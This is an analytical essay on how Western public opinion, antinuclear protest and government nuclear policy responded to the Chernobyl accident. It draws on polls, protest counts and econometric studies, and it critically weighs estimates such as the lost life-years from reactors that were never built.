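By the time of Chernobyl, American journalists had several ways to tell the story of a reactor accident. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced them in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), using television news, newsmagazine articles, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 onwards. They sorted the material into "packages", each with a central idea, or frame, and the images, slogans and examples that go with it. In the "progress" package, nuclear power is a modern technology that society needs and engineers can manage. In "runaway", people have unleashed something they can no longer control. In "public accountability", the fault lies with companies that put profit before safety and the officials who let them.

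Gamson and Modigliani found that the progress frame had few rivals until the end of the 1960s. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, the press barely covered it. The other frames spread with the antinuclear movement in the 1970s, so reporters could already use them when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* cites a 1979 *Time* cover that showed an ominous picture of the plant under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". It concludes that Chernobyl strengthened the runaway and accountability frames.

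Walske was defending the progress package to an audience that had heard the other packages for seven years. Gamson and Modigliani treated the media and public opinion as two systems that develop side by side, so their study cannot show that coverage turned Americans against nuclear power. But it helps explain why a Soviet accident could so easily become a story about American reactors.

For *The Meanings of a Disaster*, the historian Karena Kalmbach compared how people in Britain and France talked about the accident. She collected books, newspaper articles, leaflets, films and other public material, mainly from 1986–87 and the tenth and twentieth anniversaries. She analysed how each author described the causes and consequences, whether they thought the accident affected their own country, and whether they relied on stereotypes about the Soviet Union. Many wrote of drunken or careless Soviet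 workers and contrasted them with responsible Western ones. Others dismissed such stories as propaganda meant to hide problems in Western plants.

In 1986, officials in both countries blamed inferior Soviet technology, the reactor's design and the workers' mistakes, and concluded that there was no reason to question their own nuclear programmes. That May, CIA analysts wrote in *European Review* (1986) that the French were similarly confident that their safety standards far exceeded Soviet ones, and that their government was reluctant to publicise the dangers of a technology it hoped to export.

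France and Britain received similar amounts of fallout, but Chernobyl became a common point of reference in French arguments about nuclear power and was almost forgotten in Britain. Kalmbach attributes the difference to domestic conditions, including each country's nuclear policies, independent experts and antinuclear movement. She did not use internal government archives or count media coverage systematically, so her study is better at showing which explanations circulated than how many people believed them. Still, if the same official explanation preceded such different debates, it cannot have decided how either of them turned out.

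Kalmbach also argues that Europeans in 1986 took Chernobyl's Soviet setting as a reason why such an accident could not happen to them. After Fukushima in 2011, she argues, they reasoned that if it could happen in a well-organised country like Japan, it could happen to them. The European Union ran safety tests on all its reactors after Fukushima but not after Chernobyl, partly because the Japanese reactors were more like its own. Her account of 1986 fits the officials and the industry well, but many West Germans and Italians concluded from Chernobyl that their own countries could have such an accident.

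## How far did public opinion turn against nuclear power, and where?

Opposition to nuclear power rose after Chernobyl in every country where pollsters measured it, though by very different amounts. Hohenemser and Renn (1988) collected polls from eleven countries on whether people favoured or opposed the further development of nuclear power at home. Soon after the accident, opposition had risen by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, by 12 in France, and by only 6 in the United States, from 43 to 49 per cent. By 1987 opposition had fallen in every country but remained above its old level, with almost half of the increase still present.

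Britain offers the clearest comparison because its polls were only two months apart. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* reports that in March 1986, 34 per cent of British respondents wanted more nuclear power, while 53 per cent wanted either no new stations or the closure of existing ones. By May the figures were 18 and 75 per cent. In West Germany, 52 per cent supported the national nuclear programme in 1982 and 46 per cent opposed it. Shortly after the accident, 29 per cent supported it and 69 per cent opposed it, though support recovered by nearly 10 points within a year. The West German polls were four years apart, but other surveys found support growing there in the early 1980s, so Chernobyl may have changed more minds than these figures suggest.

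The percentages depend heavily on the question. Hohenemser and Renn put British opposition before the accident at 65 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in the March poll. Their American figure is 43 per cent, whereas Ahearne, the former NRC chairman, reported nearly 70 per cent opposition to expanding nuclear power. Following the answers to one question over time is safer than comparing levels from different polls.

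In six Eurobarometer surveys between 1978 and 1989, the European Commission asked people across the European Community whether developing nuclear power was worthwhile, was of no particular interest, or involved unacceptable risks. Hofrichter and Reif (1990) reported in *Evolution of Environmental Attitudes in the European Community* that the share who called the risks unacceptable rose from 38 per cent before the accident to 55 per cent in autumn 1986, and was still 51 per cent in 1989. The share who found nuclear power worthwhile fell from 43 to 27 per cent. These surveys did not capture opinion in May 1986, because the last one before the accident was in 1984 and the first one after it was in October and November 1986, according to GESIS's archive entry for *Eurobarometer 26*.

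Italian opposition to nuclear power rose from 43 per cent in 1984 to 74 per cent in 1986, and about two in three Italians were still opposed in 1989. In West Germany, supporters outnumbered opponents before the accident but made up only about 30 per cent of respondents afterwards. In France, opponents led by only 44 to 40 per cent in autumn 1986, and a year later supporters outnumbered them again, which happened nowhere else in the European Community. British support fell from 41 to 32 per cent but recovered to 40 per cent within a year.

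The recoveries in France and Britain had reversed by 1989, when opponents again led by 48 to 42 per cent in France and 44 to 35 per cent in Britain. Hofrichter and Reif connect the later decline in British support with a general rise in concern about the environment, so Chernobyl cannot account for all the opposition at the end of the decade. *The social bases to nuclear energy policies in Europe* (Franchino 2012) follows the Eurobarometer series to 2008. Five years after the accident, the share of people who rejected nuclear power had returned to its earlier level in some countries and remained higher in others.

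Most Americans already opposed having a nuclear plant in their area before Chernobyl. Gallup found that 45 per cent were opposed in 1976, 60 per cent in April 1979, just after Three Mile Island, and 73 per cent in June 1986. Without a reading between 1979 and 1986, it is impossible to tell how much of the last increase came from Chernobyl. Another Gallup question is more helpful because it was also asked in 1980. The share who wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place rose from 40 to 66 per cent after Three Mile Island, fell to 55 per cent by 1980, and returned to 66 per cent after Chernobyl.

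Some polls asked people whether they had changed their minds. CIA analysts reported in May 1986 that a third of West Germans in one survey said they had done so since the accident. Such answers need some caution because people tend to overestimate past shifts in their own opinions, as Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) found in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*.

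### Did opinion follow the fallout?

Hohenemser and Renn suspected that opinion had moved most where the fallout was heaviest. They compared each country's rise in opposition with the average dose its residents could expect over 50 years. The table gives both for six countries. The British and West German rises come from the polls in Renn's paper, and the rest from the joint article.

| Country | Average dose over 50 years (millisieverts) | Rise in opposition soon after the accident (percentage points) |
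|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.004 | 6 |
| France | 0.22 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 0.26 | 22 |
| Greece | 0.48 | about 30 |
| Finland | 0.83 | about 30 |
| West Germany | 0.95 | 23 (since 1982) |

Hohenemser and Renn found that opposition tended to rise more in countries that received a higher radiation dose. The correlation with dose was 0.82 for the immediate rise in opposition and 0.79 for the rise that remained in 1987. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that all the points lie on a rising line. About two-thirds of the variation between countries in the immediate rise was associated with dose (0.82 squared). They calculated that chance was very unlikely to have produced either correlation.

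People cannot feel a dose of one millisievert, so they cannot have reacted to the radiation directly. Hohenemser and Renn thought the public had pieced together a fairly accurate picture from the news by allowing for each source's bias. Analysts of the coverage had judged its reports of radiation levels largely accurate. In Hohenemser and Renn's view, the public response was more rational than many commentators at the time believed, because people who faced a larger risk became more worried.

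However, the correlation covers only about ten countries, so one or two of them can change it a lot. Greece received half of West Germany's dose, but opposition rose more in Greece. Sweden received five times France's dose, but on Hohenemser and Renn's graph, opposition rose about as little in Sweden as in France.

National averages also hide differences within countries, which were enormous in West Germany. The evidence is mixed on whether the people most affected by the fallout reacted most strongly. According to Bauer and colleagues' review of earlier research, attitudes in Sweden changed more among people in the areas with fallout, and among farmers and pregnant women. But in a survey of 1,965 West Germans that Renn describes, those who most needed to change their diet were no more likely to do so than anyone else. Only 15 per cent were convinced that the fallout would damage their own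 health, but more than 70 per cent, including many who felt no personal threat, wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy.

Governments in the worst-affected countries generally did more to reduce their citizens' exposure to fallout, and opposition to nuclear power rose more where they did. A parent may therefore have reacted more to official warnings, a closed playground or a ban on fresh milk than to any radiation measurement. The measures were often confusing, since shops in Bavaria could sell milk that neighbouring Hesse would have taken off the market. Hohenemser and Renn could not determine whether strong measures had caused the public's alarm or were a response to it.

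The United States received almost no fallout, so the 6-point rise there roughly indicates how much news alone could shift opinion in a country that already remembered a reactor accident of its own. Bauer and colleagues later found that physical factors such as distance explained little of how opinion moved in more than 20 countries after Fukushima, apart from how much each country relied on nuclear power. Earlier reactions to nuclear accidents, including Chernobyl, predicted it better. That finding doesn't refute the 1986 result, because most of those countries received a negligible dose from Fukushima.

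### Why settled opinions moved less

Renn's explanation for Greece was that as many as 30 per cent of people there had no opinion on nuclear power before the accident, compared with under 5 per cent in the United States, Britain, Finland and West Germany. From earlier research on Three Mile Island, he expected three reactions. Undecided people would take the accident as a reason to choose a side, become opponents and stay committed. Supporters would waver, and some would turn against nuclear power, but they might drift back if the accident did not affect them personally. Existing opponents would become more certain of their view.

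Renn called committed supporters' resistance to changing their minds an "inoculation effect". If he was right, opposition should rise most, and last longest, where many people are undecided. Something like this had happened after Three Mile Island, when opinion in West Germany, France and Britain recovered within a year, while the more undecided publics of Spain and Italy became sceptical and stayed that way.

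Hohenemser and Renn thought that the polls after Chernobyl fitted the same pattern, and the quick recovery in British support does. West Germany fits less well, because support stayed low even though few people there were undecided. Renn allowed for this by arguing that heavy fallout could also make a change in opinion last. That is plausible, but with two possible causes and so few countries, the explanation could fit almost any result.

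The Eurobarometer figures raise a bigger difficulty, because across the Community opponents gained 17 points between 1984 and 1986 and supporters lost 16, while the group in between barely shrank. In Italy opponents gained 31 points and supporters lost 26. Some supporters may have become indifferent while indifferent people became opponents, but overall the rise in opposition was mostly matched by a fall in support. The same surveys found that most Greeks were opposed even before the accident, whereas Hohenemser and Renn's poll put opponents at 28 per cent. If the Eurobarometer was right, Greece was less undecided and less unusual than that poll suggested.

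Franchino's analysis of individual answers better supports Renn's general idea. In most countries with experience of nuclear power, people on the left and right held steadier views from one survey to the next than people in the centre. The left was generally more hostile to nuclear power and the right more favourable, so people in the centre had weaker reasons to keep their position when a reactor exploded.

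### Could it happen here?

Rising opposition suggests that people blamed nuclear power itself as well as the Soviet Union, but it doesn't show what they believed about their own reactors. Renn's paper gives two figures that are more direct evidence. In an NBC News poll from the week after the accident, about 70 per cent of Americans thought that a similar accident could happen in the United States. Among West Germans, 25 per cent thought an average German reactor was as risky as a Soviet one like Chernobyl's, and another 3 per cent thought it was only slightly less risky.

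The two questions are too different to show that Americans extended the blame nearly three times as often as West Germans. An American could consider an accident at home possible but extremely unlikely, and a West German could consider German reactors much safer than Soviet ones but still too dangerous. Opposition rose far more in West Germany than in the United States.

The American figure also has no baseline, and it may have been just as high before Chernobyl. *The accident heard around the world*, in Resources, reports that after Three Mile Island 81 per cent of Canadians thought a similar accident could happen in Canada, and only 13 per cent of the French agreed that France was immune. France still went on building reactors. People can evidently accept that an accident is possible and support nuclear power anyway if they think the benefits are worth the risk.

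The NBC poll shows that most Americans disagreed with Walske, the industry spokesman who had said he didn't think such an accident was possible. The West German figures are more informative. Only about 28 per cent thought German reactors as dangerous as Soviet ones, or nearly so, but more than 70 per cent wanted a ban or a freeze. At least two West Germans in five therefore wanted to restrict nuclear power without considering the two kinds of reactor equally dangerous. They could agree with the industry that the Soviet design was worse and still reject its conclusion.

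Renn thought some of this hostility came from frustration. People had received contradictory advice about what to eat and whether to let their children play outside, and they directed their anger at the technology that seemed to have caused the trouble. This would explain why so many people who felt safe still wanted to stop nuclear power, though the surveys did not test it directly. A Dutch study reviewed by Bauer and colleagues points to a more lasting change in attitudes. After Chernobyl, most participants came to see nuclear technology as fundamentally unsafe and associated its risks with nuclear bombs.

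Greater opposition to nuclear power did not always mean greater fear of it. *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* (1990) reports on a survey of 69 residents of southwestern Washington State, conducted five months before the accident and one month after it. After Chernobyl, the residents thought and talked about a nearby nuclear plant more often, but were less inclined to expect that an accident there would give them cancer or cause genetic damage. The researchers concluded that a major accident can reduce people's sense of threat.

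One possible reason is that people could now judge nuclear risk by a real catastrophe, which had killed far fewer people than many had feared. McDaniels's two small surveys also found that people rated nuclear risks as less severe after the accident. The Washington study is weak evidence about Europe, though, because its participants lived in one corner of a country that had received hardly any fallout. Many of their answers were also unstable. Only 10 of the 18 measures showed a reliable relationship between people's first and second answers, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small changes in perceived risk in any survey.

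Reactions to Chernobyl were also closely related to people's opinions on the nuclear disputes in their own countries. *Nuclear Attitudes after Chernobyl* (Eiser, Hannover and colleagues, 1990) reports this from a survey of 840 people at universities in Australia, England, France, West Germany and the Netherlands in the month after the accident. Conservatives were more likely to support nuclear power. People who were more frightened by the news had also followed it more closely and were less inclined to avoid difficult decisions, so their fear was not uninformed panic. But people at universities are not typical of the public, and without answers from before the accident, nobody can tell how far earlier opinions shaped the reactions and how far the accident changed opinions.

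### Why protest differed between countries

Opinion is only one measure of caution, since people who tell a pollster they oppose nuclear power may do nothing else about it. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), counted antinuclear protests and their participants in four countries, using reports from one national newspaper in each. After Chernobyl, protest surged in West Germany. In Switzerland the number of protests rose only slightly, but attendance rose substantially. France had a few more protests but not many more protesters, and protest did not change in the Netherlands.

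Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute these differences to political opportunity, meaning the chance that protest will achieve something. West German activists were already fighting a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had turned against the project, while the federal and Bavarian governments were determined to go ahead with it. Protest therefore seemed both necessary and capable of succeeding. State and local authorities also imposed their own food restrictions, which undermined the federal government's assurances.

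Activists elsewhere had fewer opportunities. In France, all the major parties supported nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear movement had been weak since the Socialists took office in 1981 and continued the nuclear programme. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its decision on new stations, which left protesters without a target. Swiss activists had a target in the planned station at Kaiseraugst until the government postponed it in October.

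Contrary to Hohenemser and Renn's explanation, Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that the accident affected Western European countries to a similar degree, at least in the first weeks, when fallout varied from place to place and nobody could assess it reliably. Authorities could respond to similar conditions in opposite ways. At Kehl, on the West German side of the Rhine, they told children to keep off the grass, and the lettuces stayed in the ground. Across the bridge in Strasbourg, officials declared very similar lettuces harmless. West Germans also held mass demonstrations at Brokdorf, in the lightly affected north of the country.

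However, differences in radiation dose could still explain why protest varied among the four countries. According to the estimates in Hohenemser and Renn's article, West Germany had the highest average dose, followed by Switzerland with 0.72 millisieverts, and the Netherlands and France had much lower doses. Protest followed the same order. Brokdorf and the Rhine bridge are better evidence for the importance of politics, because people at Brokdorf reacted strongly to light fallout, and people around the Rhine bridge reacted differently to the same level of fallout.

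Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that political success also shaped public opinion. They compared opponents' lead over supporters in 1978 and 1987 with the progress of each country's nuclear programme. In 1974 each country had planned for nuclear power to supply a certain share of its electricity, and the last column of the table shows how much of that share it had reached by 1988. The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

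| Country | Opponents' lead in 1978 (points) | Opponents' lead in 1987 (points) | Share of nuclear plan reached by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |

Opponents of nuclear power had the most public support in countries where governments had built the least nuclear capacity. French and Belgian opinion had been relatively hostile in 1978, so Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people adjusted their views to events, coming to accept reactors that nothing could stop and taking stalled plans as evidence that nuclear power was a problem.

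The Italian dates do not fit this account well, because opposition there had already reached 74 per cent in autumn 1986, a year before the referendum that led Italy to close its plants. The French evidence does not fit well either. Koopmans and Duyvendak write that the French state convinced its people that the radiation had stopped at the border, but Hohenemser and Renn report that 63 per cent of the French believed their government was not telling the truth about the accident. The French may have accepted nuclear power more out of resignation than trust.

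Radiation dose and politics may both have mattered, since Hohenemser and Renn were explaining a sudden change in opinion, while Koopmans and Duyvendak were explaining protest and opinion over a decade. Widespread opposition did not always lead to large protests. By autumn 1986 an absolute majority of the Dutch called the risks of nuclear power unacceptable, but only a few dozen people had turned up at the rallies against it.

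## Did Chernobyl cause governments to abandon nuclear plans?

Chernobyl's effect is fairly easy to see in the Netherlands and Finland, where plans for new reactors were close to a decision when the accident happened. The Dutch government was about to choose sites for at least two stations. It postponed the decision, although few Dutch people protested, and the stations never opened. Finnish power companies were seeking approval for a fifth reactor in the spring of 1986 and gave up the attempt. The effect is harder to see elsewhere because many Western nuclear programmes were already shrinking.

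### What European governments did

Italy went furthest in abandoning nuclear power. On 8 and 9 November 1987, Italians voted on three questions: whether to scrap the state's power to impose a nuclear site on an unwilling town, to end payments to towns that accepted a plant, and to bar the national electricity company from nuclear projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 per cent voted yes to each. None of the questions proposed closing the country's plants, but the government took the result as a verdict on nuclear power as a whole. It stopped work on two reactors at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, and by 1990 it had closed the last working plants. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) counts four plants shut as a result of the vote, though one of them, on the Garigliano river, had stood idle since 1978. Nuclear power supplied only about 5 per cent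 of Italy's electricity, so Italy had far less to replace than France would have had.

In West Germany, Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government kept the reactors but moved responsibility for their safety from the interior ministry to a new ministry for the environment, nature conservation and reactor safety. It did so on 6 June 1986, less than six weeks after the accident and nine days before a close state election in Lower Saxony for Kohl's Christian Democrats. In August the Social Democrats, who had expanded nuclear power while governing in the 1970s, resolved at a party congress in Nuremberg to give it up within ten years, but they remained in opposition until 1998. Four large reactors under construction at the time of the accident all opened, beginning with Brokdorf in October 1986. The companies behind the reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf abandoned it in 1989 because reprocessing the fuel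 in France was cheaper, although years of protest had helped to make Wackersdorf expensive.

Before Chernobyl, Sweden already had a deadline of 2010 for closing its reactors. Csereklyei, citing research by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, writes that the government did not speed up the closures after the accident despite immense public pressure. In 1988 parliament decided to close one reactor in 1995 and another in 1996, but it dropped both dates in 1991 because of worries about jobs and electricity prices. The first reactor closed in 1999. Politicians had been thinking of softening the commitment to close the reactors, and Chernobyl seems to have prevented this, but only for a few years.

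Belgium gave up plans for an eighth reactor in 1988. Swiss voters approved a ten-year freeze on new reactors in 1990, but on the same day they refused to phase out the existing ones.

France and Britain continued their nuclear plans at first. France began building two more reactors at Civaux, in 1988 and 1991, but started no others until 2007. That gap can be explained without Chernobyl, because France already had almost as many reactors as it needed. Csereklyei notes that operators sometimes had to run plants below capacity because they had no buyers for more power. In March 1987, less than a year after the accident, the British government approved Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast. It planned three more of the same type but cancelled them in 1989, when it tried to sell the electricity industry and found that investors would not take on the cost of nuclear power.

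### Shoreham, Seabrook and the governors

In the United States, the federal government stood by nuclear power, and resistance came from the states. The county around Shoreham was already using the NRC's rule on evacuation plans to block that plant, and the rule also gave state governors a part in the planning. By October 1986, three governors were withholding cooperation from plants that were finished or nearly finished, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation plans stymie A-plant builders*.

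Richard Celeste of Ohio was the governor whose actions were most clearly linked to Chernobyl. On 7 May 1986 he wrote to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the accident was "a profound reminder" of the need for nuclear safety in the United States (Office of the Governor of Ohio, 1986). In August he withdrew his support for the evacuation plans at the state's two plants, Perry and Davis-Besse. A reply from the NRC acknowledged his concerns about Chernobyl, but also about a recent earthquake in Ohio and past problems at Davis-Besse (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1986). He had little success, as the NRC licensed Perry that autumn and a federal appeals court upheld the commission's refusal to let Ohio intervene in the licensing in March 1987 (ELR, *Ohio v. NRC*, 1987).

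The Seabrook nuclear plant stood on the New Hampshire coast, within ten miles of six Massachusetts towns. New Hampshire's governor wanted it to open, but in September 1986 the Massachusetts governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit emergency plans for those towns. In a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), he said that no planning could adequately protect people from the "real dangers of radioactive exposure" in a serious accident. The plant had cost $4.8 billion by then, and The Christian Science Monitor estimated that further delay would cost $50 million a month.

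It is hard to tell how much Chernobyl influenced Dukakis. In Clamshell Alliance's *Bird Dogging the Duke*, an activist who had followed him from event to event recalls that Dukakis came out against Seabrook at a press conference on the Monday after the explosion. The activist credits the campaigners' pressure and "political expedience". This account may not be exact, since the activist remembers Americans hearing the news on the Sunday, a day before Moscow admitted anything. Dukakis explained his position the following February in *Testimony Presented by Governor Michael S. Dukakis Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Dukakis, 1987). He relied on local geography, describing narrow beach roads, wooden cottages that offered no shelter from radiation, and a summer population of up to 200,000 in the Massachusetts part of the zone. He did not mention Chernobyl. He said that his state had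 been warning about evacuation for twelve years and that the plant had become a "white elephant" whose power would cost about twice as much as the alternatives.

The dispute over the Shoreham plant began before Chernobyl. Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, had objected to the evacuation plans since 1983. In January 1986 John Roberts, a White House lawyer and later chief justice, was already writing to his superior about the deadlock, in a memorandum held at the Reagan Library (Roberts (1986), in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*). Both the governor and the county opposed the plant by the time of the accident, though the local news site Westfair Online credits Chernobyl with having "galvanized opposition" to it.

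Money mattered at least as much. The Long Island Lighting Company conceived Shoreham in 1965 and finished it in 1984, ten years late and more than 80 times over budget, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. New York set up a public power authority to deal with what a passage later quoted by the New York State Comptroller called the "threat to the economic well-being" of Long Island from the company's investment. In May 1988 the company agreed to give up the $5.3 billion plant for one dollar in return for guaranteed electricity rate increases.

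The federal government tried to stop governors from blocking nuclear plants by refusing to take part in emergency planning. In October 1987 the NRC dropped its requirement that state and local governments participate, which allowed utilities to write the plans themselves. In November 1988, ten days after Dukakis lost the presidential election, Reagan ordered federal officials to draw up plans wherever states refused to. The Los Angeles Times article *Reagan Acts to Curb States' Ability to Block A-Plants* reports that Dukakis called the order "wrong-headed" and that a spokesman for Cuomo called it a thinly disguised plan to open Shoreham.

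New York's legislature had not ratified the first Shoreham agreement, so the state and the company signed another in February 1989. The NRC licensed the reactor six weeks later, according to *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012), but it never sold any power. Seabrook did start up, in June 1990, after costs of $6.6 billion had helped bankrupt three of its owners, according to RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook*.

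All three governors used a rule that resulted from the Three Mile Island accident. Chernobyl probably made two of them more willing to use it, and it gave Celeste his opening argument. But Chernobyl did not by itself stop a finished American reactor. Shoreham failed because its state government had opposed it for years and its owner needed a way out of its debts.

### Causes that came before Chernobyl

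American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so Chernobyl could at most have helped to prevent a revival. Csereklyei describes an industry in trouble well before Three Mile Island. Demand for the round-the-clock power that reactors supply grew by 6 to 7 per cent a year in the 1960s but began to shrink after the 1973 oil crisis. Some plants cost ten times their budgets. After Three Mile Island, utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders. Construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977.

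Several European governments had also turned away from nuclear power before Chernobyl. Austria voted against it in 1978, Spain's Socialist government froze work on five unfinished reactors in 1984, and Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in March 1985. West Germany ordered its last reactors in 1982. Even without Chernobyl, Western countries would have built far fewer reactors in the 1990s than in the 1970s.

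In yearly figures, Chernobyl's effect on nuclear plans is hard to separate from that of falling oil prices. In 1985 Saudi Arabia raised its output from about 2 million barrels a day to 6 million, and by the spring of 1986 oil had lost more than half its value. Cheap fuel weakened the case for new reactors in the same months as the accident did.

### Two attempts to measure the effect

Csereklyei used data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 to try to isolate the effect of nuclear accidents. She measured how much reactor capacity each country began to build each year, allowing for energy consumption and the previous year's construction. She estimated the effects of three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small experimental reactor in Switzerland. She found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, but that Three Mile Island and Lucens did not. She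 reached the same conclusion in the version she published in 2014.

Her estimate for Chernobyl is −0.82 on a logarithmic scale. She takes this to mean that countries would have started 82 per cent more capacity each year without the accident, but it corresponds to a fall of about 56 per cent, so they would have started more than twice as much. The fall shrinks to about 42 per cent if she also allows for a steady downward trend over the whole period. Neither percentage is very reliable, because most countries started nothing in most years and a logarithmic scale is poorly suited to zeros.

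Looking at countries individually, she found that Three Mile Island had a very large effect in the United States, lasting to the end of her data, and that Chernobyl had essentially none. Finland's long pause also fitted Three Mile Island better than Chernobyl, which is odd given what happened to the fifth reactor in 1986. She found no significant effect of Chernobyl in Italy because she counted construction starts, and Italy had been starting so few reactors that there were few starts to prevent. Her measure misses closures and half-built plants, which is where the Italian decision took effect.

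Her method also favours finding effects. She let each accident's influence last from one year to the whole remaining period, ran 30,504 versions of the calculation for each country, and kept the one that fitted best. With so many versions, some patterns will fit by chance. She herself calls some results "highly questionable", such as an apparent effect of Lucens on China. She also found no relationship between a capital's distance from Chernobyl and how long construction in that country suffered. Interest rates and inflation had no significant effect either, which is slight evidence against the economic explanation, though she had complete figures for only two countries and did not test construction costs. Matthew Fuhrmann, whose study she reviews, concluded that Three Mile Island also reduced construction internationally.

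A more ambitious study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), argues that the fossil-fuel industry exploited the accident. It first compares the growth in working reactors in 34 countries before and after 1986. The average country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year after 1986 than before. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the drop was about 0.7 a year, while in the others it appeared only after the economists adjusted for national wealth or long-term trends. Democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, so their growth also had more room to fall. Qian's summary of an earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), attributes the drop to longer construction delays in democracies and reports that it was greater in those with large fossil-fuel reserves.

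This comparison cannot isolate Chernobyl's effect because it sets all the years before the accident against all the years after it. Any other lasting change in the mid-1980s will also look like an effect of the accident. Counting working reactors rather than orders adds another problem. A reactor that opened in 1985 had usually been ordered in the early 1970s, so a shortage of orders after 1978 would show up as a shortage of new reactors around 1990. More than 20 American reactors first produced power after the accident because their owners had begun them long before. Counts of orders show almost the reverse of what the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). Relying on the same counts of working reactors, he wrote that Chernobyl had ended nuclear construction in the United States and that Three Mile Island had had very little effect.

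### Who gained from the accident

Makarin and colleagues are more persuasive on how interest groups behaved. They matched the votes of members of Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014 with the campaign donations each member received from fossil-fuel companies. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, they were less likely to support it and more likely to oppose it. This shift does not simply reflect the hostility of members from coal or oil states, because the researchers compared the same politicians over time. It was concentrated in close votes and in 37 bills that directly affected nuclear development.

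Fossil-fuel companies also raised their donations relative to other firms, by about 40 per cent in the 1986 election cycle, 49 per cent over the following decade, and far more after Fukushima. The first two estimates are only weakly significant, and they come mostly from companies that began to donate. Existing donors did not clearly increase their gifts. Two-thirds of the 1985–86 cycle had passed before the reactor exploded, and oil companies had other reasons to seek support in Congress while the price of oil was collapsing. The link between donations and votes is stronger evidence than the rise in donations, but companies may have given more to politicians who were already changing their minds.

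Makarin and colleagues collected the three best-selling daily newspapers in each state for the six months before and after the accident. They used ChatGPT to identify advertisements and judge whether each article on nuclear energy was favourable. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after Chernobyl, but newspapers that already depended more on their advertising printed more antinuclear articles. Twice as much fossil-fuel advertising, relative to that of other large companies, was associated with over 20 per cent more such articles. Before the accident, the papers' coverage had followed similar trends. Editors may have been protecting their advertisers' interests without being asked, or these papers may have served regions where readers worked in coal and oil and had less sympathy for nuclear power.

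Britain offers a neater test because unions openly sponsored Labour politicians. The miners had lost a year-long strike against Margaret Thatcher's government in 1985, and her ministers saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. In parliamentary speeches from 1983 to 1989, members of parliament (MPs) sponsored by mining unions increased their antinuclear speeches after Chernobyl by about 0.13 a month more than other MPs did, when the average MP gave 0.02 a month. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The miners' MPs also didn't start talking more about hospitals, health or clean water, as they might have if they had become more concerned about safety in general.

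However, the gap opened only in 1987, as a general election approached and the government approved Sizewell B. Only a tenth of the antinuclear speeches mentioned Chernobyl, while 43 per cent mentioned coal. MPs who represented miners had good reasons to attack Sizewell that year even without Chernobyl. Parliament seldom voted on nuclear matters, and the reactor went ahead despite their opposition.

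The evidence fits an account in which the accident frightened people and groups that competed with nuclear power then found it easier to persuade the public. It does not show that the fossil-fuel industry invented the fear of reactors. Opinion had already shifted by May 1986, before donations or speeches could have had much effect.

### The 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues also estimated the health effects of not building these reactors. A country that does not build a reactor usually burns more coal or gas, and the smoke shortens lives. Using satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020, they found cleaner air in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opened. They converted the difference into fine-particle pollution and then into life expectancy, and concluded that one more plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They also calculated that Chernobyl had prevented the construction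 of 389 reactors worldwide, by multiplying the drop of 0.3 a year by 34 countries and 38 years. Together the two figures give a loss of about 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

They warn that the total "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after the accident, when a new nuclear plant may have replaced more or less coal than in the 1980s. They could not estimate how many meltdowns might have occurred at the reactors that were never built, so they do not claim that the world would have been better off with those reactors.

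The estimate has larger problems than the ones they mention. The 389 missing reactors outnumber all those that existed in 1985, and they attribute every one to Chernobyl. The American share is based on 173 reactors that would have opened if growth had continued as before, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident. They also multiply a pollution estimate for a whole plant, which often has several reactors, by a count of individual reactors. All three problems raise the total, probably by a lot. Tabarrok also thought the index used to convert pollution into life expectancy was on the high side, but he still considered it almost certain that Chernobyl had killed more people through dirty air than through radiation. He may well be right, because even a small fraction of 318 million years would exceed most estimates of the radiation toll. But Chernobyl would have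 to have stopped at least a few dozen reactors, which the European cases, unlike the American ones, make plausible.

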